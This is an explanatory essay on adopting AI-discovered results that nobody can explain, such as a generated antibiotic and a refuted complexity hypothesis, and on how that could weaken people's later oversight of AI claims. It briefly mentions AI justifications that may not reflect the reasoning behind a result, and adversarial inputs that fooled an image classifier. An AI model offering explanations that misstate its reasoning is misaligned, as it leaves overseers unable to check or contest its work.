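# Adopting AI-discovered results nobody can explain, and the cost to future oversight

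## What is an unexplained result?

An unexplained result is a finding, design or method that has passed its field's accepted tests, although no one can say why it is true or works. Medicine and engineering have long had such results. AI systems now produce many more, including proteins, drug candidates, materials, game strategies and mathematical proofs. People have to decide whether to use each result, how much to build on it, and how hard to keep looking for an explanation.

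Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is a familiar example that involves no AI. US regulators approved it in 1998, and doctors prescribe it to adults with excessive sleepiness from narcolepsy, sleep apnea or shift work. Cephalon sells it as Provigil. On the current label, *PROVIGIL (modafinil) tablets* (2022), the section on mechanism (the chain of causes by which a drug produces its effect) begins: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) starts from that sentence and asks how a drug could be so widely studied and prescribed while nobody knew how it worked. He answers that drug companies have long proceeded by trial and error. Researchers give a new substance to mice, and if the mice improve with no obvious harm, the substance can go on to human trials and approval. The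 trials have to show that the substance works, but not why it works.

"Unknown" is a matter of degree. Cephalon follows that sentence with several clues. In the test tube, modafinil binds to and blocks the dopamine transporter, the protein that clears the signaling chemical dopamine from the gap between nerve cells. Mice engineered to lack the transporter get no wakefulness from the drug. These findings seem close to an explanation, but haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, counteracts the wakefulness that amphetamine produces in rats and has no effect on the wakefulness that modafinil produces. Szabadi (2025), in *Functional neuroanatomy of dopaminergic arousal systems*, reviews the brain circuits involved and still treats the drug's mode of action as unresolved. Knowing the mechanism would probably help settle whether modafinil can be addictive. Szabadi describes it as having no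 addictive potential, whereas Cephalon reports that monkeys trained to give themselves cocaine also gave themselves modafinil.

### Opacity, missing reasons and unknown limits

Calling an AI result unexplained can mean that nobody can follow how the system reached it, that nobody knows why it is right, or that nobody knows when it will stop being right. People easily switch between these meanings, which causes a lot of confusion.

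Philosophers call a system opaque when people cannot follow how it works. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) traces the idea to Paul Humphreys, who in 2004 called many computer simulations opaque because they perform too many steps for anyone to directly inspect and check most of them. Deep neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, are opaque in the same way, both in training and in use. Among later philosophers, Creel distinguishes knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how one particular run went, with its hardware and input data. Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned.

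A system can also be a black box, with visible inputs and outputs but hidden workings, simply because its owner keeps those workings secret. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is an example. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, but the kind that matters for unexplained results remains even after the owner has disclosed everything.

A missing reason is a gap in what people know about the world, and it can exist even when the method that found the result is fully transparent. Anyone can inspect every step of a trial-and-error search in mice and still not know why the resulting drug works. For a drug, the missing reason is the mechanism, and for a theorem it is something like the idea that makes the proof work.

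The limits of an unexplained result are also harder to find. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the worry that AI systems will generate theories that predict accurately but leave scientists unable to argue about them, extend them or "know when they break." People can find some limits by testing. Patients in modafinil trials tolerated 400 milligrams a day, but the trials gave no consistent evidence that this dose helped them more than 200 milligrams. That limit is useful, and nobody needed to know the drug's mechanism to find it. But tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to test. People who know why a result holds can make a decent guess about the rest.

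A recent antibiotic shows how far apart these gaps can be. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) searched for new drugs against gonorrhea. They trained neural networks on yes-or-no records of whether each of 38,765 compounds stopped the bacterium from growing, then used the networks to help screen more than 45 million molecular fragments. They gave one promising fragment to a generative model, which expanded it atom by atom into about 6.9 million complete molecules. After filtering these and the output of a second generator for predicted potency, toxicity, novelty and ease of manufacture, the team tried to make 27 compounds and succeeded with two. Of those two, only NG1 stopped the bacterium from growing, at a concentration of half a microgram per milliliter.

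At that point NG1 was a fully unexplained result. The training data recorded only which compounds stopped the bacterium from growing, not what they did inside the cell, so nobody could learn the mechanism from the data.

The researchers then found an explanation. Fluorescent dyes showed that NG1 made the bacterium's membranes leaky. Karolinska Institutet's *Designing novel antibiotics against priority pathogens using generative AI* (2025) describes how its scientists searched for the drug's target with an assay that detects which of the bacterium's proteins change solubility when the drug is present. LptA, which helps carry a building block of the outer membrane into place, stood out. The gene for LptA also became more active as the dose rose. If NG1 interferes with that transport, it should strengthen polymyxin B, an older antibiotic that binds to part of the same building block, and it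 did when the team tested the combination. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that LptA is very probably the main target.

Nobody can yet explain why the generative model arranged NG1's atoms as it did, but that hardly matters for the biology. How NG1 works is now mostly understood. Chemists know its target, but they do not yet know how to design molecules that act on it. The team made 74 variants of NG1, of which eight worked, and the best was about 32 times weaker than the original.

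The team knows NG1's limits only in part. Resistance arose in roughly four cells per hundred million at eight times the lowest effective concentration. The drug inhibits the two *Neisseria* species that cause disease but did not inhibit the other bacteria the team tried. It reduced infection in mice, but no one has yet shown what it does in patients. A second compound from the same project, DN1, cleared a skin infection in mice, but MIT News describes it as disturbing membranes broadly, with effects not limited to a single protein. DN1 falls somewhere between NG1 and modafinil in how well its action is understood.

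### Verified and understood findings

A mathematical proof can establish that a claim is true without anyone understanding why. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) comes close to treating opacity as a distraction. It argues that discoveries have always come from strange places, that the justification that followed made them scientific, and that once there is a mathematical proof, the opacity of the network behind it is irrelevant. That is right about whether the claim is true.

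In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish verified findings from understood ones. A verified finding is a claim that someone has checked by methods the field accepts, such as a trial, an independent replication or formal verification, in which a computer checks step by step that a proof follows from its stated assumptions. Verification does not make a claim certain. Replication shows only that a result is robust, and formal verification helps only if the formal statement captures what people meant and the checking program is sound. An understood finding is a verified finding that people in the field can also explain, defend and contest. For example, researchers have verified that modafinil keeps people awake, but they at best half understand why.

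Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension means that people can explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. Critical assessment means that they can challenge the result and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention means that the community can keep using the necessary skills without becoming wholly dependent on a particular AI system. They expect comprehension of AI results to remain feasible in many cases, but think over-reliance on AI erodes the other two abilities more easily. For example, a department might be able to explain the account of NG1 and LptA but employ nobody who could run the experiment that would show if it was wrong.

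They ask this of the community as a whole, so no single biologist has to understand everything, as long as the understanding is spread across people whom others can question and who train their successors. They also concede that understanding comes in degrees, so the line between a verified result and an understood one is a judgment call. Modafinil shows how hard that call can be, because there are many clues about how it works and they fit only partly.

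We need two labels even when a trustworthy source supplies correct answers, because being told something can give a person knowledge but usually not understanding. A patient whose doctor says that modafinil works now knows that it works. *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (Grimm 2019) collects the arguments that understanding is different. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, pointed out that a student can know on good authority that certain statements prove a theorem and still not see how they fit together, and nobody else can see it for the student. Alison Hills treats understanding as an ability to draw conclusions in a new case, and people do not usually acquire abilities by being told things. The polymyxin experiment illustrates Hills's view, because someone who knew only that NG1 kills the gonorrhea bacterium would have had no reason to expect the two drugs to work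 better together.

Grimm himself thinks the contrast is overdrawn. He was waiting at Paddington Station in London when he heard an announcement that a passenger's illness had delayed the train. Everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late, just from being told. The announcement was enough because the passengers already knew how an illness on board can hold up a train, and needed only the one missing fact. When an AI result goes beyond what a field knows, its experts have much less background knowledge to help them understand an explanation, and if the result is unexplained, nobody has an explanation to give them. So "understanding cannot be taken on trust" is too strong as a general law, but about right for the hard cases.

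People can have an illusion of understanding, which is the belief that they understand something better than they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) covers Henk de Regt's argument that feeling one understands is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and Carl Hempel's older complaint that a poor explanation may satisfy the person who asked for it. AI systems can write an explanation for nearly anything on request, but *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* warns that a justification an AI system generates may not reflect the reasoning that produced the result. Having an explanation on file is therefore not enough to make a verified finding understood, because somebody also has to be able to use the explanation and challenge it.

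### Intellectual debt, and what adopting a result involves

Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people use answers before they know why the answers are right. He introduced it in July 2019 in two essays, *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* in *The New Yorker* and, a day later, *Intellectual Debt* on Medium. He later reworked the material into the 2022 chapter that opens with modafinil. Zittrain thought people should worry about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right," as well as about the bias, mistakes and misuse that critics of AI mostly wrote about at the time.

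Zittrain modeled the phrase "intellectual debt" on technical debt, the engineers' term for hasty fixes that make a system harder to understand later. In 2012, for example, the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine patch to its transaction software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or make payments. The trouble lasted for days while the bank tried to work out what had gone wrong. With intellectual debt, people likewise benefit from a result now and leave the explanation for later. Sometimes they find it quickly, sometimes after about a century, as with aspirin, and sometimes never. Zittrain doesn't object to using unexplained results in general, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He is concerned that machine learning extends this old habit of the drug industry to a seemingly unlimited number of other fields. The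 debt metaphor makes the situation sound a little better than it is, because intellectual debt isn't recorded the way a bank records its loans.

Verification debt, unlike intellectual debt, is the checking still to be done on a claim that later work already relies on. Modafinil has plenty of intellectual debt but much less verification debt, because people ran the trials. A laboratory that plans its next ten compounds around an untested prediction has a lot of verification debt, even if the prediction came with a convincing explanation.

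Adopting an unexplained result can mean using it, building on it, or giving up the search for the reason. A doctor who prescribes modafinil is using an unexplained result, and a chemist who designs a new stimulant on the assumption that modafinil works is building on one. The search for the reason has not stopped in modafinil's case, since Szabadi was still working on it 27 years after the drug's approval. Heidari and Mohseni do not object to doctors giving patients a treatment that has proved itself in trials while others try to explain it. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) raises, as a deliberate provocation, the case for giving up the search. It suggests that some discoveries may rest on mathematics that AI systems can share with each other but cannot explain to people, and that human attempts to understand might then only slow things down. It also says that models which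 predict without explaining are harder to supervise, falsify and verify.

That last point concerns oversight, meaning people's ability to check, contest and reject what an AI system claims or does. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can establish that a black box is reliable without knowing how it works, provided that other methods can independently check its results. Somebody has to know those methods well enough to notice when their results conflict with the machine's. A field that keeps adopting results nobody in it can explain may not still have such people when the next claim arrives.

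## How could using unexplained results make later claims harder to check?

People can check some of today's unexplained results without understanding them. Modafinil went through trials although nobody knew how it worked, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody follows. The simplest worry about unexplained results, that people cannot check what they cannot understand, is therefore too general. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* raises this worry with a scenario in which AI systems produce "transcendent knowledge" that nobody can verify or control, and which people might then use as they would the word of an oracle.

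A more careful argument grants that a result has passed its tests, and looks at the claims that come after it. It runs roughly like this:

1. People use results that pass their tests, explained or not, because the benefits are immediate.
2. Researchers and AI systems then combine those results and build new claims on them.
3. Checking a new claim well takes more than a single test. Somebody has to choose the conditions to test, know what the claim depends on, and judge whether it is plausible.
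4. People can do much of this only because they know why earlier results hold.
5. So the more results a field adopts and leaves unexplained, the worse its people become at checking new claims.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4. If independent tests or other AI systems can do the job that explanations do now, the conclusion doesn't follow. Heidari and Mohseni think they can't, at least not fully. They argue that people who understand their field's results can predict, diagnose and fix failures, including those of the AI systems they depend on. An AI system that is accurate today may not be accurate in a new domain, and confirming its accuracy there requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the system itself.

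Heidari and Mohseni also consider the obvious objection that scientists have always given up some understanding. Most physicists could not derive the results behind their own instruments, and most researchers leave their statistical calculations to software. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when one group of people stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to somebody else, such as a toolmaker or a specialist, whom others could still question. AI can take over a task without any person holding the understanding, and it can take over the checking too. Their reply depends on whether understanding did usually pass to other people in the past.

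Step 4 could fail people in six ways, and evidence against one does not rule out the others. Zittrain gives three reasons to worry about intellectual debt, and each matches one of the six. He argues that people cannot predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual situations, that systems will interact in ways nobody has tested, and that research will shift from basic science toward applied technology, so fewer people will look for explanations. Elsewhere in the chapter, he touches on two more, that people lose the warnings theory can give and that a good record can falsely reassure them. He says much less about the sixth, in which errors pass from one claim to the next.

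### Nobody knows where a result will fail

People who know why a result holds also know roughly what it depends on, so they know where to look for failures. As an example of what can happen without that knowledge, Zittrain describes Inception, a Google neural network that identified cats in photos very accurately. Its builders knew how they had made it but not how it got a given picture right. MIT undergraduates changed the pixels of a cat photo too slightly for people to notice, and Inception classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. They also painted a 3D-printed turtle that the system classified as a rifle from every angle. Other researchers used similar changes to produce errors in systems that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, and Zittrain points out that insurance payments could give someone a reason to do this in practice.

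Those demonstrations are old and depend on an adversary, but unexplained results can make later claims harder to check even without one. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but nobody is designing conditions to make an alloy fail. Suppose an AI system finds an alloy that resists corrosion in fresh water, and someone then claims that it will hold up in seawater. An engineer who knows why the alloy resists corrosion has some basis for judging the new claim before testing it, but without that explanation the engineer has to start again for each new condition anyone proposes.

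Software engineers face a version of this problem. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) describes the gap between what a program does and what its maintainers can explain. Code written by an AI system can pass its tests even though no maintainer has a working theory of how it might fail. The paper argues that the consequences appear "at the moment of failure," when the repair needs reasoning that nobody available can do. Maintainers may not notice the gap earlier because the knowledge they lack comes from practice and is hard to put into words, which makes its absence hard to see.

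This route would look weak if explained and unexplained results failed about equally often outside the conditions they were tested in. Drugs would be a natural test case, because some have known mechanisms, others don't, and doctors give both kinds to patients unlike those in the trials. It's not obvious how the comparison would come out, because a wrong explanation can make people confident that a result has limits it doesn't have.

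### Combinations go untested

Two results that are each reliable can still cause problems when used together. Ten new drugs, for example, form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more (2^10 − 10 − 1). Twenty drugs form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Zittrain says that as drugs with unknown mechanisms proliferate, the number of tests needed to find bad interactions "must scale exponentially." This is true for testing every combination, but the number of pairs grows only with roughly the square of the number of drugs. In practice, he says, people find the interactions after the drugs reach the market and bad things start happening.

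Most of the 1,013 combinations don't matter because no patient will ever take them. It is hard to tell which ones do, but knowing the mechanism helps, as it did when the team behind NG1 chose to test it with polymyxin B.

Zittrain's best example involves no machine learning. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest used copy of a book about fly genetics on Amazon cost more than $1.7 million. The next cheapest cost $2.1 million, and both prices were rising every day. Eisen worked out that one seller always charged 99.83 percent of the other's price, while the other charged 127.059 percent of the first seller's. He guessed that the first seller had a copy and wanted to undercut the competition slightly, and that the second had none and planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone ordered. Each round raises the price by about 27 percent, which takes a $50 book past a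 million dollars in 42 rounds.

Both pricing rules were very simple, yet the sellers did not foresee the result, so understanding the parts of a system does not prevent bad interactions between them. The rules' simplicity did make the problem easy to diagnose, since Eisen needed only the prices and some arithmetic. If two opaque models had set those prices, he could have seen that something was wrong, but identifying the cause would have been much harder. Zittrain adds that intellectual debt can build up between systems that nobody formally connected, in which case nobody is responsible for it. His example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which algorithmic trading wiped more than a trillion dollars from US stock indices for 36 minutes.

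The seriousness of this route depends on how many people or products must interact to cause a problem. If nearly all harmful interactions involved just two components, and testing a pair was cheap, people could test every pair and do without the explanations. Ten components, for example, would need a manageable 45 tests. The route would also look less serious if well-understood components interacted badly as often as unexplained ones and took as long to fix.

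### Later claims rest on earlier ones

An error in an early result can spread to everything built on it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how this begins in ordinary research with a chatbot. A researcher starts with a tentative question, and within a dozen prompts a language model can find literature, propose a mechanism, outline experiments and write code. The question then looks like a research program, although nobody has checked its central claims.

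Celik and Al-Hashimi blame two pressures. The first, which they call temporal asymmetry, is that AI generates material much faster than experts can evaluate it. Even a single sentence can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. The second, the cognitive gap, is that evaluating the material can take more expertise and attention than the researcher has, especially if it falls outside their field. The two pressures make each other worse because fast generation adds more connected material to examine, and the sources and early decisions become harder to reconstruct if the researcher puts off examining it.

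In *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026), verification debt begins when someone relies on an unchecked idea, for example by designing an experiment around it or using it as a premise for another claim. A researcher can leave a speculative idea unchecked without creating debt, as long as everyone can see that it is speculative. Once people rely on it, each further step makes an error more damaging and its origin harder to find. Researchers also get used to the line of reasoning and can mistake that familiarity for understanding. The paper adds that for much of the history of science, an idea seldom got far before someone could question it, because people both proposed and questioned ideas at human speed.

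Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that a claim carrying verification debt may well be true, but the basis for relying on it is incomplete. Scientists can never eliminate this debt entirely, because they never establish every proposition beyond doubt, and research would stop if they tried. Celik and Al-Hashimi therefore want researchers to identify the unresolved claims that matter for the next important decision, and either check those claims or have a named person accept the risk.

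Their subject is claims that nobody has checked, whereas an unexplained result has passed its tests. But a result that passes its tests can still be wrong, and small chances of error add up. Suppose an argument needs 50 results, each of which is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the argument would fail about two times in five.

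In about three-quarters of the failures, exactly one of the 50 results is wrong, but the arithmetic doesn't show which one, so someone has to find it. A person who understands the results may notice that the failure looks like what would happen if, say, number 31 were false, while someone who knows only that all 50 passed their tests has to retest them.

The independence assumption may not hold if the same AI model produced all 50 results, because the model may have made the same kind of mistake in several of them. When errors cluster like this, the chance that all 50 results are right is higher (in the extreme case, 0.99), but if one result is wrong, others are more likely to be wrong too. The wrong results may also agree with each other, so consistency is no longer good evidence that they are right. Celik and Al-Hashimi likewise argue that agreement among AI agents that share sources or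 methods does not count as independent evidence.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a particularly bad form of this, which it calls "replication laundering." One AI system makes a claim, a second cites it as prior evidence, and the claim then reappears as confirmation of itself, though nobody has done a new experiment. People could detect the loop by following the citations, but only if someone had recorded where each claim came from.

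There is good evidence from theoretical computer science that this problem can be prevented. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, or ETH. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nobody had proved this, but researchers used it to derive many other results about which problems are hard. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, points out that those other results take the form "If ETH is true then" a given problem needs a certain amount of time. So anyone can list the ones that have lost their support.

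ETH was about as large an unchecked foundation as a field can have, yet when it fell, there was little confusion about what had depended on it. If other fields could trace the consequences of a wrong result as quickly, this problem would matter much less. But few laboratory sciences write papers that make this tracing easy. Celik and Al-Hashimi, among others, propose dependency maps to help with this.

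### Implausible claims stop standing out

Scientists dismiss many claims without testing them because the claims conflict with something they already understand, which saves a lot of work. For example, an engineer can reject a perpetual motion machine without building it. Theory is also useful when its predictions turn out wrong, because people learn that there is something they had not understood. Zittrain describes this as advance warning of trouble.

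He worries that people who rely on prediction without theory will be easier to mislead. With enough data, some things will correlate by chance, and he cites an almost perfect correlation between the divorce rate in Maine and the amount of margarine people eat. Nobody takes that correlation seriously, because nobody can think of a way for either to cause the other. But if an AI system reported an equally strong correlation between two little-studied proteins, a biologist might have no grounds for dismissing it.

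Each time an unexplained result is adopted and turns out to be right, "I can't see why that would be true" becomes a weaker objection to the next one. A reviewer who has wrongly doubted nine odd results from an AI system has good reason to be less skeptical of the tenth. The tenth result then gets less scrutiny, whether or not it should. The field loses a quick way to screen out bad claims, even though its reviewers have acted reasonably.

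The filter also rejects true results. A refutation of ETH contradicted an assumption that a whole field had built on, and anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have been wrong. It came with a machine-checked proof, so its plausibility hardly mattered. People may therefore be able to give up this filter in mathematics without losing much, but drugs and materials have no equivalent of the proof checker.

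An experiment could test this route fairly directly. Researchers could mix false claims with true ones and give them to experts in two areas, one where people can explain most accepted results and one where they can't. If experts in both areas caught the false claims equally well before running any tests, theory was not helping them much.

### A good track record replaces inspection

The longer a system goes without an obvious mistake, the harder it is to justify paying someone to check it. Zittrain compares people who rely on such a system to a chicken that sees the farmer bring feed every day and expects this to continue. *The future of fundamental science* similarly suggests that scientists may soon follow AI strategies they do not fully understand, trusting "empirical payoffs rather than derivations."

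It is reasonable to trust a system with a good record. If a system has answered 300 questions correctly in a row, its error rate on questions like those is probably below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would answer all 300 correctly only about one time in twenty. Philosophers who think reliability is enough would say that a system should earn trust this way. But the 300 answers are evidence about questions of the same kind, and AI systems are most useful on questions that nobody has asked before.

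A second problem is that somebody had to score those 300 answers. If people stop inspecting answers because the record is good, the record stops being informative. An error that nobody looks for is counted as a success, or at least not as a failure, so the system's reputation keeps improving even though the checks it was based on ended years ago. People who no longer inspect answers may also lose the skill to do it, though that is a separate empirical question.

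A record of past attempts can mislead people even when they have no AI system to trust. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), another *Computational Complexity* post, reprints notes written two years earlier on why people believed that certain problems have no fast algorithm. One of these is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list of integers add up to zero. The known method takes time proportional to the square of the list's length, and most researchers believed that nothing much faster exists. The main reason in the notes is that many people had tried to find a faster method and failed, which "is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." The post deliberately presents the notes as out of date. Years of failed attempts were good evidence about the methods people had tried, but weaker evidence about what a very different kind of searcher would find.

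Audits would show whether a good record leads people to inspect AI systems less and miss errors as a result. If laboratories and hospitals kept spot-checking their systems at the same rate after years of good performance, the record would not be replacing inspection. If they checked less, but surprise audits found no more hidden errors in long-trusted systems than in new ones, the reduction would have been justified.

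### Effort moves from explaining to finding

Somebody has to explain these results, and other work may pay better. Zittrain calls this the most profound of his three reasons. Companies can use machine learning as readily as universities can, often have more of the data, and may be satisfied with answers that lack a theory. If they don't publish those answers, the academics who would most like to explain them won't know they exist. Public funding can also steer academics away from explanatory work. Zittrain quotes a protein-folding researcher who complained that the field's most prestigious papers tend to be those that collect very large data sets, and that conceptual papers earn far less prestige.

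Evans and Duede (2025), in *After science*, an essay in the journal *Science*, describe a broader change in which people's ability to control nature is starting to exceed their understanding of it. In some cases, control seems possible with no understanding at all. In their account, curiosity used to drive people to understand nature, and that understanding often brought control. If whole areas of science now provide control without understanding, scientists may become less curious and engaged, and so ask fewer new questions. Very few algorithms have any curiosity built in to make up for this. They conclude that science will have to rely more on human curiosity, even though that curiosity may be declining.

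Research incentives mostly discourage explaining results that already work. The neuroscientist Grace Huckins, in Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025), observes that grant applicants often have to emphasize practical problems, such as how their research will help fight disease. *The Industrialization of Research* argues that Genesis, the US government's program for AI-driven science, reflects the priorities of the institutions that built it, and that industrial partners favor questions that are easy to compute and likely to make money. Explaining a result that already works seldom meets either of those criteria.

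Explanation can fall behind even if incentives don't change. Heidari and Mohseni note that if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it, the share of verified findings that anyone understands must fall. Suppose a field verifies 100 results in its first year, this number grows by 30 percent a year, and people can explain 60 results a year.

| Year | New results | Total so far | Explained so far | Share explained |
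|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 2 | 130 | 230 | 120 | 52% |
| 3 | 169 | 399 | 180 | 45% |
| 4 | 220 | 619 | 240 | 39% |
| 5 | 286 | 904 | 300 | 33% |

After five years, people have explained only about a third of some 904 results, even though nobody slowed down. Real growth can be much faster than 30 percent. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics at once. *Open No More* (2026), also on *Computational Complexity*, judged that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades, and that the field would need a while to process it. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, mathematicians were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, when this second batch arrived a month later.

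The table's weakest assumption is the fixed 60. If explaining also grew by 30 percent a year, the share would stay at 60 percent, although the number of unexplained results would still rise every year. The ETH case suggests that explaining can speed up a lot. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof meant to be simple, and OpenAI had arranged for three complexity theorists, including Impagliazzo and Paturi themselves, to study the original. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

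However, ETH was one of the best-known hypotheses in its field, so it was bound to attract that kind of attention. The obscure results in the October release are a better test. If the wait for explanations of those results keeps getting shorter each year too, even as output grows, then using unexplained results won't make later claims harder to check in this way.

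## What happened with earlier methods that worked without explanation?

If using unexplained results makes later claims harder to check, we should see this in older cases. Doctors gave patients aspirin, ether and lithium long before anyone knew how they worked, and the Royal Navy protected its crews from scurvy more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. The drugs mostly turned out well, but the navy lost its scurvy cure for decades and hardly noticed.

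### When did scientists explain aspirin?

Zittrain uses aspirin as an example of an intellectual debt that ended when researchers found an explanation. He dates aspirin's discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995. His source for the second date is a University of Chicago Chronicle news item, *How aspirin works* (1995), about how a team led by the biochemist Michael Garavito worked out the way aspirin disables an enzyme called PGHS. Aspirin splits in two, and one part sticks permanently inside a tunnel in the enzyme, where it blocks the raw material from reaching the core.

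But scientists knew before 1995 that PGHS was aspirin's target, as the University of Chicago Magazine (1995) noted that October. Proteopedia's *Aspirin effects on COX aka PGHS* credits the main discovery to John Vane, who found in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, the hormone-like messengers that trigger inflammation. Three other researchers identified the enzyme in 1975, and Vane won a Nobel Prize in 1982. A usable explanation therefore took 74 years, and Garavito's team added the atomic detail 24 years later.

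The detail still mattered because the body has two forms of PGHS, as several groups had found in about 1991. One does routine work in nearly all cells, including the stomach's, and the other appears mainly during inflammation. Aspirin disables the first form completely and blocks the second only partly, which is why people who take large doses for arthritis can get ulcers. Garavito recalled that the drug industry had recently agreed that nobody could build a better aspirin, but thought the difference between the two forms might make one possible.

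Drug companies soon brought out celecoxib and rofecoxib, which mostly spare the first form and are easier on the stomach. In 2004, Merck withdrew rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, because a trial had shown that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Nine years earlier, the Chronicle's item had mentioned that aspirin seemed to protect the heart through its effect on the first form. That was a hint that sparing this form might have a drawback, but nobody could have worked out from it how serious the drawback would be.

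Another danger of aspirin came to light after Vane's discovery. In the early 1980s doctors linked the drug to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing children who developed the syndrome with others who had had similar infections. Knowing about prostaglandins hadn't led anyone to expect the link. Aspirin is therefore fairly weak evidence for the argument, because although the explanation led to new drugs, people mostly found the dangers by watching patients, both before and after Vane's discovery.

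### Why could doctors use anesthetics, lithium and metformin safely?

General anesthesia has gone without a full explanation for even longer. Surgeons in Boston first demonstrated ether in public in 1846. Researchers now know many of the proteins in nerve cells that anesthetics act on, but they still disagree about how this makes a person unconscious. Patients do well anyway because an anesthetist stays with them throughout, sees the drug's effect within minutes and can reduce the dose. The anesthetist can notice that a patient has stopped breathing without knowing how the drug causes unconsciousness.

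Watching patients closely doesn't show in advance who will react badly to an anesthetic. In 1960 two doctors in Melbourne, Michael Denborough and Richard Lovell, described a young man with a broken leg who feared the anesthetic more than the surgery, because ten of his relatives had died after being anesthetized. Before anyone could explain the reaction, a family history of such deaths was the only warning. Researchers later traced the reaction, malignant hyperthermia, to muscle cells that release too much calcium, usually because of an inherited fault. Doctors can now test the relatives of affected patients, choose safer anesthetics for them, and treat the reaction with a drug that reduces the calcium release.

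A mistaken idea led to the discovery that lithium treats mania. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a toxic substance in the body caused mania, and he looked for it by injecting guinea pigs with compounds from urine. He added lithium to help one of the compounds dissolve. The guinea pigs became placid, so he tried lithium on patients with mania and reported in 1949 that they improved. Researchers have since found several enzymes that lithium inhibits, but they have not settled which of these effects, if any, steadies people's moods.

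Lithium is also dangerous, because a poisonous dose is not far above a helpful one. Several Americans died in the late 1940s after using lithium chloride as a substitute for table salt. A blood test for lithium levels made the drug usable. Doctors typically aim for about 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per liter, and signs of poisoning become common above roughly 1.5. They also know that the kidneys clear lithium, so they can predict that dehydration or certain blood pressure pills will raise the level. Doctors could explain where the drug goes in the body without knowing why it treats mania.

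Metformin, a diabetes drug, is a similar case. *The Legibility Problem*, by Carter, points out that millions of people have taken it for decades and that scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Its close chemical relative phenformin caused a dangerous build-up of acid in some patients' blood, and regulators in many countries took it off the market in the 1970s. Metformin carries a much smaller risk, but without a full account of how either drug worked, researchers could not easily be sure of this from the chemistry. US regulators approved metformin only in the mid-1990s, after doctors in Europe had used it for nearly four decades. Doctors still check patients' kidneys, because the kidneys remove metformin from the body.

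These three drugs count against the strongest version of the argument, since people used them for decades and got better at using them. But the conditions were favorable. Doctors could see or measure a drug's effect in each patient, and could usually lower the dose or stop in time. A lithium tablet also contains the same chemical wherever a pharmacist buys it. The Royal Navy did not have this last condition, which is easy to overlook.

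### How did the Royal Navy lose a cure for scurvy?

Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. It makes the gums bleed and bruises spread, can reopen old wounds, and is fatal without treatment. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind took twelve sailors with scurvy and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Two others took diluted sulfuric acid and two took vinegar, but neither acid helped much.

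Lind published this in 1753, but the navy did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795. The James Lind Library mentions that some people see this delay as one of the most foolish episodes in medical history, but it partly defends the officials. They were receiving many suggestions about scurvy, and lemon juice was an old idea. Lind had also recommended heating the juice to make a concentrate that would keep at sea. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, so later observers who tried the concentrate found no benefit.

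When people didn't know why a remedy worked, they supplied a wrong explanation. Kodicek (1969) describes how seventeenth-century physicians thought lemons and oranges treated scurvy because they were acidic, and often used vinegar or sulfuric acid instead. Lind's trial was evidence against this idea, but people still believed it after his death.

Thomas Trotter, a naval physician, reported in 1800 that he had cured scurvy with pure citric acid crystals prepared by a London chemist. In *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid*, he claimed that the crystals worked as well as the freshest fruit and cost less than the juice. A surgeon on HMS *Superb* added that his patients on the crystals had returned to duty, while patients with milder symptoms who started lemon juice the same day were still on the sick list. But citric acid contains no vitamin C and cannot cure scurvy, so something else must have caused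 the recoveries. The surgeon's comparison was too loose to show this, and it wrongly made the crystals look better than the juice.

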